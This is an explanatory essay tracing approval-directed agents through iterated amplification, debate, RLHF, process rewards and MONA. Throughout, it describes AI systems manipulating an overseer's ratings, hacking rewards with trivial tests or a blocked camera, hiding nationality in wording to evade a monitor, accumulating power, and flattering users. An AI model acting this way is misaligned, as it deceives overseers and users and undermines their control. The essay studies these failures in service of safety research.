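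He gave an example from his own programming. He had written a function that used a simple rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation, and the rule performed poorly. He could instead have labelled some examples with the method he preferred, and trained a model to predict his choice and request more examples when its predictions were uncertain. Such a component would be approval-directed and easy to build, but its decisions are simple enough for a person to label.

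Harder decisions raise another problem. Hugh makes plans, and one way to predict what he will do is to infer his goal and plan towards it. A predictor that is good at planning but bad at inferring goals may work well in training and later produce an excellent plan for something Hugh doesn't want. IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* also lists the worry that goal-directed processes inside such an agent could eventually overpower the rest of it.

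In the original post, Christiano called this probably the most important follow-up question, and he didn't claim to have solved it. In the discussion on LessWrong, he said his largest concern was whether approval-directed parts would form an approval-directed whole. He said building an agent this way might be more fragile than building a goal-directed agent from goal-directed parts.

### Limits of Hugh's judgement

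Arthur takes an action only if it expects Hugh to approve, so it won't use a brilliant idea that it expects Hugh to reject. In chess, it would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano writes that the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by whichever is lower, Arthur's ability or Hugh's.

One of his replies was that hours of hypothetical thought would already make Hugh a better player than he is in a real game. Another was that Hugh could rate smaller decisions, such as Arthur's choices about which lines of play to examine next, instead of the final move. A person can often tell whether a line is worth examining further even if he couldn't search a million of them himself. Together, these choices could produce play that is far better than Hugh's own and too subtle for him to follow.

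This works for chess because players know a lot about how to search. It is less clear that Hugh could judge every step of a new kind of scientific reasoning. Christiano was only "cautiously optimistic" that approval-directed agents could be as useful as goal-directed ones without an extremely powerful overseer. He later relied on copies of the AI to strengthen the overseer.

### Actions that change the judge

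Shortly after the post appeared, a reader asked whether Arthur would show Hugh an argument that would give him alien values and make him rate Arthur highly. Christiano replied that Arthur's choice of action can affect the rating in two ways. It determines which action Hugh rates, and it may change how he rates. Arthur is supposed to ignore the second effect.

Suppose playing Hugh's favourite song would put him in such a good mood that he rated everything 0.2 higher. In either mood, he would rate dusting 0.1 higher than playing the song.

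| Hugh's mood | Rating for the song | Rating for dusting |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Improved by the song | 0.7 | 0.8 |

A robot that maximises the next rating it actually receives compares 0.7 for the song with 0.6 for dusting, and plays the song. Arthur instead compares how Hugh would rate the two actions in the same mood. It may be unsure which mood Hugh will be in, but dusting would get the higher rating in either one. This requires Arthur to know how Hugh would rate the actions it doesn't take.

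The comparison is less reassuring if the change would make Hugh rank the actions differently. Suppose he would rate leaving him alone at 0.9 and manipulating him at 0.1, while a manipulated Hugh would rate them at 0.2 and 1. If Arthur thinks there is a probability p that he will have been manipulated by the time he gives his ratings, the expected ratings are:

- leaving him alone: 0.9(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.9 − 0.7p
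- manipulating him: 0.1(1 − p) + p = 0.1 + 0.9p

Arthur manipulates Hugh if p is above 50%. But p depends on what Arthur itself will do, so Arthur will manipulate Hugh if it expects to, and leave him alone if it doesn't. Christiano said it was hard to know which would happen. A robot that maximises the next rating it actually receives doesn't have this ambiguity, because it compares 0.9 with 1 and always manipulates him.

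Christiano relied more on two other safeguards. First, each action should be too small to contain a whole plan for taking control. Second, Arthur should predict how Hugh would rate an action if it didn't take place. The action then can't influence Hugh, which in the example means setting p to 0.

Other people could exploit self-fulfilling beliefs too, especially if Arthur learns from ratings that someone enters later. Suppose Arthur expects burglars to reach its controls tonight and give a top rating to its having unlocked the back door this afternoon. Arthur then unlocks the door, which lets the burglars in. Christiano considered most such cases obscure but worth keeping in mind. Limiting who can enter ratings would help only if the limit still held after a break-in.

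### Persuasive descriptions

An action can mislead Hugh even if it is never taken, if he has to look at a description of it. Christiano acknowledged in the follow-up that a search for approval might find actions that distort people's judgement just by being viewed. He noted that some researchers consider this a deal-breaker.

The danger depends on how many options Arthur searches. If it has ten possible movements at each step, it compares only ten descriptions. If it compared whole 20-step plans, it would have 10²⁰ to choose from, and a few might hypnotize anyone who read them. In a later discussion, Christiano said that the search would find such a plan only if Hugh had to approve or reject it as a whole. He added that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that proposes the actions.

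But Hugh can't judge a small action, such as a movement of the robot's arm, unless he knows what it is for. One reader of the 2014 post remarked that moving a foot means little by itself, even if it is the first step towards releasing a dangerous virus. Hugh therefore has to understand Arthur's plan before he can rate its first step, which brings back some of the risk that small actions were meant to avoid. Christiano thought that approving plans was still easier to make safe than ordinary goal-directed behaviour, since people can watch a plan unfold and intervene.

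### Goals that return through Hugh

Another objection is that Hugh will judge actions by their consequences, as Christiano says he should. Suppose he does this perfectly, and his rating for each action equals the total reward that would follow if Arthur continued in the best possible way. Arthur then chooses what a perfect reward maximiser would choose. Arthur probably also has to think about the distant future to predict the ratings. Choosing actions by one rating at a time therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent thinks only one step ahead.

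Hugh might also approve of giving Arthur more power, such as the house keys and later his bank password, so that Arthur can do more for him. Each step may look sensible, and Arthur could end up with a great deal of control even though Hugh would have approved of every action. Hugh could refuse to approve steps that go too far, but a designer who foresaw the same dangers could write a reward function that penalises those steps, so approval would have no advantage in that case.

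The two approaches differ more when somebody makes a mistake. A designer who rewards a robot for seeing little mess may not foresee that it will switch off its camera. An approval-directed robot would predict how Hugh would rate switching off the camera, and he would see at once that it doesn't clean anything. Arthur would take a harmful action only if Hugh failed to recognise the harm when considering that action, or if Arthur wrongly predicted Hugh's rating.

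The disadvantage is that Hugh has to do more of the thinking. With a good reward function, a machine can discover plans that no person would have recognised as useful in advance. An approval-directed agent loses some of that ability in return for a human check on each decision.

### Approval without the later training scheme

Christiano later developed iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a family of methods for training such agents with the help of AI systems. Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety and the algorithms of the brain, doubts that any of these methods would work very well. In March 2026 he tried to separate the original idea from these methods in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*.

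Byrnes takes up a comparison that Abram Demski made in 2018, between an AI that tampers with its own reward function and one that tampers with its overseer:

| What the AI maximises | How it could cheat | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The future output of its reward function | Edit the function so that it gives higher numbers | Judge every plan with the current function |
| A person's future evaluation | Deceive or brainwash the person | Judge every plan by the person's current standards |

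The current reward function usually gives a low score to a plan to replace it, and a person who hasn't been brainwashed usually objects to a plan to brainwash them. Unlike Christiano's original rule, this version evaluates plans, so it depends more on the judge's ability to resist a persuasive plan.

Demski had identified two problems with putting it into practice. A person can't inspect every plan. Even a human considers several plans per second, or millions a year, and Byrnes estimates that a useful AI would need billions or trillions of evaluations. The AI therefore needs a learned imitation of the person, which may give wrong answers. The imitation also has only the person's knowledge, so it can't assess a plan that depends on physics the person has never heard of.

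IDA was partly an attempt to solve these problems. Byrnes looks for clues in human pride instead. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and has come to take pride in being honest. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, but he doesn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. Although the trick might impress the real Hugh later, Alex already imagines Hugh being appalled by the plan. Byrnes attributes this feeling to a hypothetical inborn drive he calls Approval Reward.

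If this account is right, a mind can judge its plans by how another person would see them and still be highly intelligent. Byrnes argues that some people stick to a virtue even when they are sure nobody will find out, or when the people they care about most will despise them for it. This is hard to explain if they only want praise later.

Pride is an unreliable safeguard, however. Byrnes acknowledges that Alex might still trick Hugh if he had other reasons to. The Hugh that Alex imagines may also have different values from the real one. A person can even model their behaviour on a cartoon character, who can't correct any misunderstanding. One commenter saw this as a problem for AI too, because nothing would correct the imagined approval if it drifted from what is actually good.

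The analogy doesn't solve the problem of knowledge either. Someone who studies string theory may take pride in acting as Jesus would approve, but Byrnes points out that Jesus can't check the physics. Byrnes says the post contains no plan for making AI safe. In the discussion of an earlier post, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he had expressed strong concerns that Approval Reward would not work in a generally intelligent AI, although he had no proof that it couldn't.

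## Building a stronger overseer step by step

Hugh can't check physics he has never learned, which limits what Arthur can safely do for him. Christiano gives the example of an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and give up everything the AI might achieve with ideas that people don't understand. Christiano wanted to avoid this choice by making the overseer more capable along with the AI.

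### Hugh asks Arthur for help

Christiano described the basic idea, which he called bootstrapping, on 21 December 2014, nine days after sharing his main post on approval-directed agents. Hugh, the human overseer, may consult Arthur, the agent, while rating Arthur's proposals. With enough time and help, Hugh can oversee an agent slightly cleverer than himself. His ratings then train a better Arthur, which helps him give better ratings, and the cycle continues until Arthur's abilities are limited by the available technology rather than by Hugh's understanding.

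Suppose Arthur proposes knocking down a wall to enlarge the living room, and Hugh doesn't know whether the wall supports the floor above. Hugh asks one copy of Arthur to find the house plans, another to check which way the beams run, and a third to look for pipes. He can understand each answer, and together they let him rate a proposal he couldn't have judged alone. Like Arthur, the copy that looks for pipes chooses the actions Hugh would rate highest, and Hugh can ask more copies to help him rate those actions.

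If Arthur takes 10,000 actions a day and sends Hugh a random one in 500, Hugh has only 20 to rate. At first Arthur is a poor assistant, so the ratings are only as good as Hugh's own judgement.

A cleverer Arthur might also use its position as adviser to mislead Hugh. In his follow-up post, Christiano added a second system that could point out faults in Arthur's proposals. He admitted that a rebuttal would come too late if the proposal itself threatened Hugh or took over his computer. He also knew of no research on this kind of bootstrapping.

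### Methods that keep working

Christiano's *Scalable AI control* (2015) explains why he wasn't satisfied with an overseer who works alone. He wanted methods that would keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems became more capable. He called such methods scalable and gave two examples of methods that aren't.

In one example, a user presses a button to reward an AI for planning parties. This works as long as the AI is a mediocre planner. A world-class planner will produce the plan that looks best to the user, which may not produce the best party, and it may find ways to manipulate or threaten the user into pressing the button. If the same AI earned its own income from parties, it would use its full ability. Christiano wanted to minimise this gap between what AI can do for people's values and what it can do for other ends.

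The other method is to train a car to copy a human driver. The copy never becomes much better than a person, however good the learning algorithm is. People take a few tenths of a second to react to brake lights, even when they expect the car in front to slow down, so a perfect copy will also react late. At 30 metres per second, a delay of 0.3 seconds adds 9 metres to the stopping distance.

Christiano would accept a method that made future systems 1% harder to build. He objected to methods that would need unknown insights or a lot of extra work later. He also thought that AI would probably turn out well without special effort, but he considered worse scenarios for the same reason a car designer thinks about crashes.

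MIRI's 2016 agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, credits Christiano with the scalability argument and applies the demand to all eight of its research topics. Taylor and colleagues consider a solution unsatisfactory if it works only because the system hasn't discovered some fact or thought of some strategy. They also say that Christiano strongly influenced two of the topics, which is clear evidence that his posts and conversations shaped another group's agenda. One of the two is "informed oversight", the problem of getting a system to act in ways its overseer can accurately assess.

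Taylor and colleagues' discussion of informed oversight shows that an overseer can fail even if it is cleverer than the system it oversees. For example, a program that writes novels could copy an obscure book and reword it, which is much easier than detecting the copying. Christiano had suggested that the program should also produce a report, such as a list of the books it borrowed from, and that the overseer should reward an informative report even if the report lowers the novel's rating. But Taylor and colleagues point out that nobody knows what a report would have to contain to reveal kinds of cheating the designers haven't thought of.

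### From ALBA to iterated amplification

In 2016 Christiano turned bootstrapping into a more explicit proposal called ALBA. He summarised the cycle in January 2017 in slides also titled *Scalable AI control*, which include the first line of a function named "hopefully_aligned_agent". An expert trains a weak agent through demonstrations, feedback or IRL. The expert and the agent then work together, taking longer to think, and find better decisions than the agent would alone. These decisions train the next agent. A critic's post, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, writes the cycle as

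A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

Here H is the human and A[n] is the agent after n rounds. Amplification combines the human with many copies of the agent into a slow but capable team. Distillation trains a single fast agent to do what the team does.

Christiano hoped to keep the extra computation low. In March 2017 he gave an example in which safer training takes 10% more computation, and the training program consults the team once for every 10,000 times it runs the agent. If running the team takes 1,000 times as much computation as running the agent, consulting it adds another 10%, for a total of 20%. He thought there might be as much as a 50% chance that the basic strategy would eventually work for agents trained with model-free RL, which learn what to do without planning in a model of the world.

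Training one agent continuously would be more efficient than training a long series of agents. But the agent would help to define its own reward, and could manipulate it in a way that rewards more manipulation. Christiano suggested that the human should sometimes decide without the agent's help, or consult an older version of the agent.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested a version for answering questions, which they called iterated amplification. Their main example is comparing two designs for a public transit system. A person's quick judgement may be badly wrong, and waiting to see how the systems perform would take ten years. The person therefore asks copies of the model which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness can be split again, for instance into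 how well each design serves particular groups of passengers. Somebody still has to weigh a cheaper system against a more reliable one, and the model is supposed to learn such value judgements from how the person combines the answers.

Four processes run at the same time:

1. A person splits some questions into parts, copies of the model answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. A program records each decision.
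2. A second model learns to imitate the person's decisions, because a person could not do this often enough.
3. The second model takes the person's place and answers many more questions with the help of the copies.
4. The first model learns to give the resulting answers directly, without splitting the questions.

At first the model answers at random, so the person gets no useful help. The model then learns the simple answers that the person can give alone, which makes it useful for slightly harder questions. If every question splits into three, after ten rounds one direct answer can replace a tree with 3¹⁰ = 59,049 small questions at the bottom. The model may reach that answer in a completely different way, without working through the tree.

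AlphaZero improves similarly, by learning to choose the moves its own search recommends. But the rules of Go determine who has won, while the only standard in iterated amplification is how the person splits questions and combines answers. Christiano and colleagues present this reliance on the person as an advantage over IRL, which would need an accurate model of human thinking to work out what people would want if they could think better.

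### What the 2018 experiments found

The experiments used five artificial tasks, and a short program, rather than a person, split up the questions. One task resembles a game in which each of 64 people always passes a parcel to the same person, and the model has to identify who holds it 40 passes after Anna. The program uses the model to find who has the parcel 20 passes after Anna, and then who has it 20 passes after that person. The program can look up single passes, so it can answer questions about two or three passes without the model. Once the model has learned to answer those, the program can use it to answer questions about four to seven passes, and so on up to 63.

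The other tasks were to evaluate a chain of definitions, add up the values that match a pattern, find the shortest path through a network, and find a label attached to a group of connected points. The model learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers, and needed about twice as much computation per question. But it used the splitting program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. If a person had done the splitting, this would have saved much human work.

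The experiments showed that a model can learn steadily from a team that includes copies of itself, even though the team's answers keep changing. They did not test whether people can split up realistic problems, a limitation noted in the paper. They also did not test safety, since the tasks involved no human values and gave the model no opportunity to harm anyone.

### Small losses that add up

Answers that required more levels of splitting were slightly less accurate, because each depended on several easier answers. If two answers are each right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right about 98% of the time.

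A similar loss could affect values. If each round of training keeps 99% of what matters to the human, 50 rounds keep

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

For a system to keep 95% of its good behaviour through 50 rounds of amplification, each round would have to preserve 99.9% of it. If each round also made the system 10% more capable, it would end up about 117 times as capable. Christiano recognised in 2017 that the probability of failure might grow exponentially over the rounds, in which case amplification would have to do more than preserve good behaviour.

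One remedy is for later rounds to repair earlier losses. Suppose each round loses 1% of what remains but restores 10% of what is missing. The share s that remains then settles where losses and repairs are equal:

0.01s = 0.1(1 − s), so s ≈ 91%

The splitting program in the 2018 experiments had a simple safeguard of this kind. It returned a question mark when the copies gave inconsistent answers, but this can't catch a mistake that all the copies share. It is also unclear what would count as a repair. A reward function might match human happiness perfectly in ordinary life but assign no sensible value to the unfamiliar situations that a much more capable agent could create.

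Another remedy is to take fewer, larger steps, but then each overseer faces a system further beyond its own ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this trade-off in a chain where a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees the next. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to measure skill. An overseer rated G succeeds against a system rated H with probability

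1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

and the chain holds only if every step succeeds. As an invented example, suppose overseeing is easier than escaping, so that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over a system of equal general ability. The last system in the chain is 800 points more capable than the first overseer.

| Steps | Gap in general ability at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
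|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are best here, and eight are worse because there are more chances to fail. Without the 400-point advantage, a single step would be best, but it would succeed only 1% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then estimated the ratings from games between language models. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the best chain succeeded 9.4% of the time in a simulated escape, 10.0% in a search for malicious code and 13.5% in the party game Mafia. It succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, but a judge who guesses is right half the time. These are rough estimates for models from early 2025, which were only playing the part of a dangerous AI. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although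 an overseer corrupted at one step may be useless at the next.

### Can every judgement be split up?

Christiano invited criticism of his approach. In *Prize for probable problems* he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that it was doomed.

Iterated amplification fails if people can't break hard judgements into easier ones. Someone who recognises a friend's face or finds a poem moving usually can't divide that judgement into questions for strangers to answer separately. An experienced engineer may also sense that a bridge design is wrong before they can say why.

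Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting a question only has to help a little. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them. The copies can work one after another if the parts depend on each other. Unlike people in an organisation, they have no careers or rivalries to get in the way. The trained model can also consider the problem as a whole.

These are good answers to the complaint that splitting is inefficient. They don't help with a judgement whose parts are useless on their own, and the experiments provide no evidence about such cases because the researchers chose tasks that a program could split.

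### What the training step might produce

Even if the team always gives good answers, the model that learns from them may develop aims of its own. One of the robots discussed earlier spared the vase only while its owner was there to scold it. Similarly, a model could copy the team on every training question and behave differently later.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, separates this problem from the quality of the team's answers. He asks four questions about each proposal:

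| Criterion | Question | What it means for amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Does training reward the right behaviour? | The team has to give good answers |
| Inner alignment | Does the trained model really pursue what training rewards? | The model must not acquire other aims while it learns from the team |
| Training competitiveness | Can developers afford the training? | Running the team must not cost too much |
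| Performance competitiveness | Is the finished system as useful as its rivals? | Splitting questions must not exclude the best ideas |

Amplification mainly addresses outer alignment, so Hubinger considers it together with other safeguards. In one version, the overseer inspects the model's internal workings from time to time during training. Others add relaxed adversarial training, which looks for descriptions of situations where the model might misbehave and penalises it for them. One version also trains the model to win the team's approval instead of copying its answers, which makes it closer to Christiano's original agent.

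The team may be better at such inspections than an unaided person, because it can use many copies of the current model. But it needs tools that reveal what the model is doing, and the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that such tools still reveal only part of it. Christiano listed robust learning among the unsolved problems in his 2017 slides, and that March he called robustness probably the largest technical uncertainty in the scheme.

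### How much help improves a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, a related way to strengthen an overseer. Iterated amplification divides a question into parts for separate copies of an AI to answer, whereas in a debate each AI defends one answer to the whole question and has a reason to expose its opponent's mistakes.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people in five experiments. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as mirror life. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, which was false half the time, accuracy did not improve.

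The debate clearly helped, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. By design, about half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, which made the false statement easier to accept. Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate helped AI judges less consistently. In one test, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. This inconsistency matters for bootstrapping because AI systems would do more and more of the judging in later rounds.

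Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. The strong model solved programming or logic problems, the critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, where judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In these cases the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. A single criticism provided almost all the benefit. The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five combinations, but it suggests that developers should test both the critic and the judge before relying on them.

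Further replies can help when a model trains on the judge's decisions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an experiment with a deliberately weakened judge. When the exchange ended after one answer and one criticism, the critic could easily sway the judge. Letting the answering model respond to the criticism made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy nearly to the level reached with a normal judge and no response. The answering model also began to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic.

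## Approval as a training signal

Amplification and debate are ways to improve an overseer's judgement. Developers also need a way to train a system on that judgement without asking a person to rate every action. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, which included Christiano, showed that a few hours of human feedback could be enough to train a system this way.

### Learning a reward function from short clips

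Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down or demonstrate. One of their examples is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot with a single leg. Three processes run side by side:

1. The robot moves around, and RL adjusts its behaviour to maximise the sum of the rewards that a neural network predicts.
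2. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. The network learns to predict rewards that explain the person's choices.

The noisy-choice model again links rewards to choices, here with β = 1 and applied to the total predicted reward over each clip. If the totals are 3 and 1, the person should pick the first clip 88% of the time. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. This lowers the figure to 84%.

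With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary RL trained on the true reward across eight simulated robot tasks. On seven Atari games it used 5,500 comparisons, and the results were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the agent learned more from this than from the game's score. In Q*bert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the researchers' time.

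People took three to five seconds to make each comparison and gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, while the computing for one Atari game cost about $25, so reducing the number of comparisons further would have saved little money.

The comparisons have to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected all of them at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept the same rally going forever. The network had learned only part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part.

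### What the method owes to earlier work

Like the 2014 posts, the method takes its goal from a person's judgement instead of a formula, and uses a model to predict that judgement so that the person rarely has to give it. But Arthur, the agent in the posts, takes the single action that Hugh would rate highest after long consideration. The raters in 2017 spent a few seconds on something that had already happened, and the agent maximised predicted reward summed over time. Because it maximised a sum over time, it resembles the robot that hid Hugh's glasses to get better ratings later. It couldn't interfere with its raters in this way during the experiments, because it existed only in a simulation and they were outside it.

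The 2017 paper doesn't cite the posts. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues. TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone presented in 2009, also learns a reward function from human feedback. These earlier systems handled much simpler tasks. Akrour's group asked people to compare whole runs, while the 2017 team used short clips and collected about 100 times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time. Christiano and colleagues describe scale as their main contribution.

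The connection to the posts therefore rests on Christiano's authorship and a general resemblance, while the debt to Akrour and Wilson is documented. The paper says that its method could be seen as a special case of CHAI's CIRL framework in which the human can act only by stating preferences, but it doesn't say that the method came from CIRL. Unlike the robot in an assistance game, the agent also can't plan around answers it hasn't received yet. It maximises the average prediction of several reward networks, while a separate program picks the clips on which those networks disagree most.

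### Rating steps and rating outcomes

Language models often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so a developer can reward either the answer or the reasoning, a choice that hardly mattered for backflips.

Suppose the household robot has to work out how many boxes of six eggs a family needs for eight days at three eggs a day. It writes that 8 × 3 = 28 and that 28 ÷ 6 = 4. Four boxes is the right answer, but both steps are wrong. An outcome reward looks only at the end:

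R = 1 if the final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

The robot gets full marks. A process reward instead adds up a score for each step,

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

and the robot gets nothing for either calculation.

Outcome rewards are easy to obtain wherever a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but they don't show which step caused a failure. Process rewards do, but *VeriGate* (2026) notes that their scores usually come from a learned model, which can be biased and open to reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, adds that process rewards are harder to collect.

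The choice between process and outcome rewards depends partly on what the developer needs. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) recommends outcome rewards where a reliable and complete test of success exists, and process rewards in most other cases. Rewarding correct answers takes fewer labels if only the number of egg boxes matters, but the steps also matter if the robot is teaching a child arithmetic.

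Step ratings can also help to find correct answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes an experiment in which reward models picked the best of up to 500 solutions to a problem. The models trained on step labels did significantly better than those trained on outcomes, whatever the amount of training data. A larger model supplied the step labels for this experiment, which made the comparison affordable but left out some of the errors that human raters would make.

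The two kinds of feedback can overlap. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model to judge whether a solution is correct, rewarding only the final verdict. Checking the solution's steps makes a correct verdict more likely, so the training also strengthens this checking.

Rating each step doesn't remove an agent's incentive to plan for future ratings, although it resembles Christiano's use of approval. If training maximises the sum of the ratings, r₁ + r₂ + …, the agent can still gain by taking a step now that makes later steps easier to score well on.

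### Optimising one step ahead

A method from Google DeepMind removes this incentive. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of counting all the rewards expected later, as ordinary RL does, training favours the action with the highest value of

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off later, but only if the overseer expects them to. The overseer has to judge each action without waiting to see what it leads to.

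MONA targets "multi-step reward hacking", in which getting the undeserved reward requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, suppose the household robot first writes a checklist for cleaning the kitchen and then cleans. Its owner rates the checklist by whether every item makes sense, and the cleaning by how many items are done.

| Checklist | Reward for the list | Reward for the cleaning | Total |
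|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary RL trains the robot to write the easy list. Under MONA, the reward for the cleaning doesn't affect how the robot writes the list, so training doesn't favor the easy one. Training favors the thorough list only if the owner also rates how much the list covers.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. In the first, which closely resembles the checklist, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary RL, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code, even though both models received the same feedback.

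In the second environment, the same kind of model decided on invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary RL, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this changed the ordinary RL model's decisions but not those of the MONA model, which scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

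A mistake in one run suggests that the monitor did not teach the model to hide its reasoning. The researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden code. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent gains 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. The game ends when a camera detects the first box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. An honest solution of 5 moves would earn 0.95 points, while a dishonest one of 15 moves would earn 1.85. Ordinary RL found the dishonest solution, but MONA didn't.

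### Where the foresight comes from

The protection depends on how the overseer arrives at the approval. At the safest extreme, the overseer approves an action only if it would help with the plan they would carry out themselves, which rules out any plan they couldn't have made. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the overseer will often do better to estimate how useful an action is if the agent continues the task. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the agent finish and bases the approval on the result, which is ordinary RL.

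Some methods between these extremes bring the problem back. In one version of the loan task, approval was based on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from each rewritten application. The model being trained soon learned to slant its wording so that the copy would infer the applicant's nationality. A prediction market could fail similarly. Traders who noticed the code would correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer would reward the cheating without understanding it.

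Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing the exact approval with a learned estimate. Two models predicted how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour and how likely it was to be part of the cheating, and the agent's reward was the difference. The first two columns below come from data that Google DeepMind had released, and the third from Heath's best run with learned approval:

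| | Ordinary RL | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cheated | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last column is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has had little chance to discover how to cheat. Heath's run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. His design also needs examples labelled as cheating, whereas MONA's appeal is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise cheating.

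Even when MONA works, it can keep a system from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game where it played a move that top players first took for a mistake and later saw was brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a mistake wouldn't have approved it, so a system trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Christiano accepted the same limit for Arthur. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They developed it for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow.

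MONA also does not prevent a single action from earning undeserved approval. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough to judge, as Christiano had recommended for Arthur. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, which Arthur was supposed to lack.

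MONA is the closest of these training methods to the 2014 proposal. Farquhar and colleagues write that Christiano's approval-directed agents set out "a similar conceptual target", which they formalise and make testable. This is better evidence of influence than a citation alone, though they don't say that the post gave them the idea.

### Flattery

The kind of reward hacking that MONA can't prevent has already reached many people. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

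OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of what made a ChatGPT update sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

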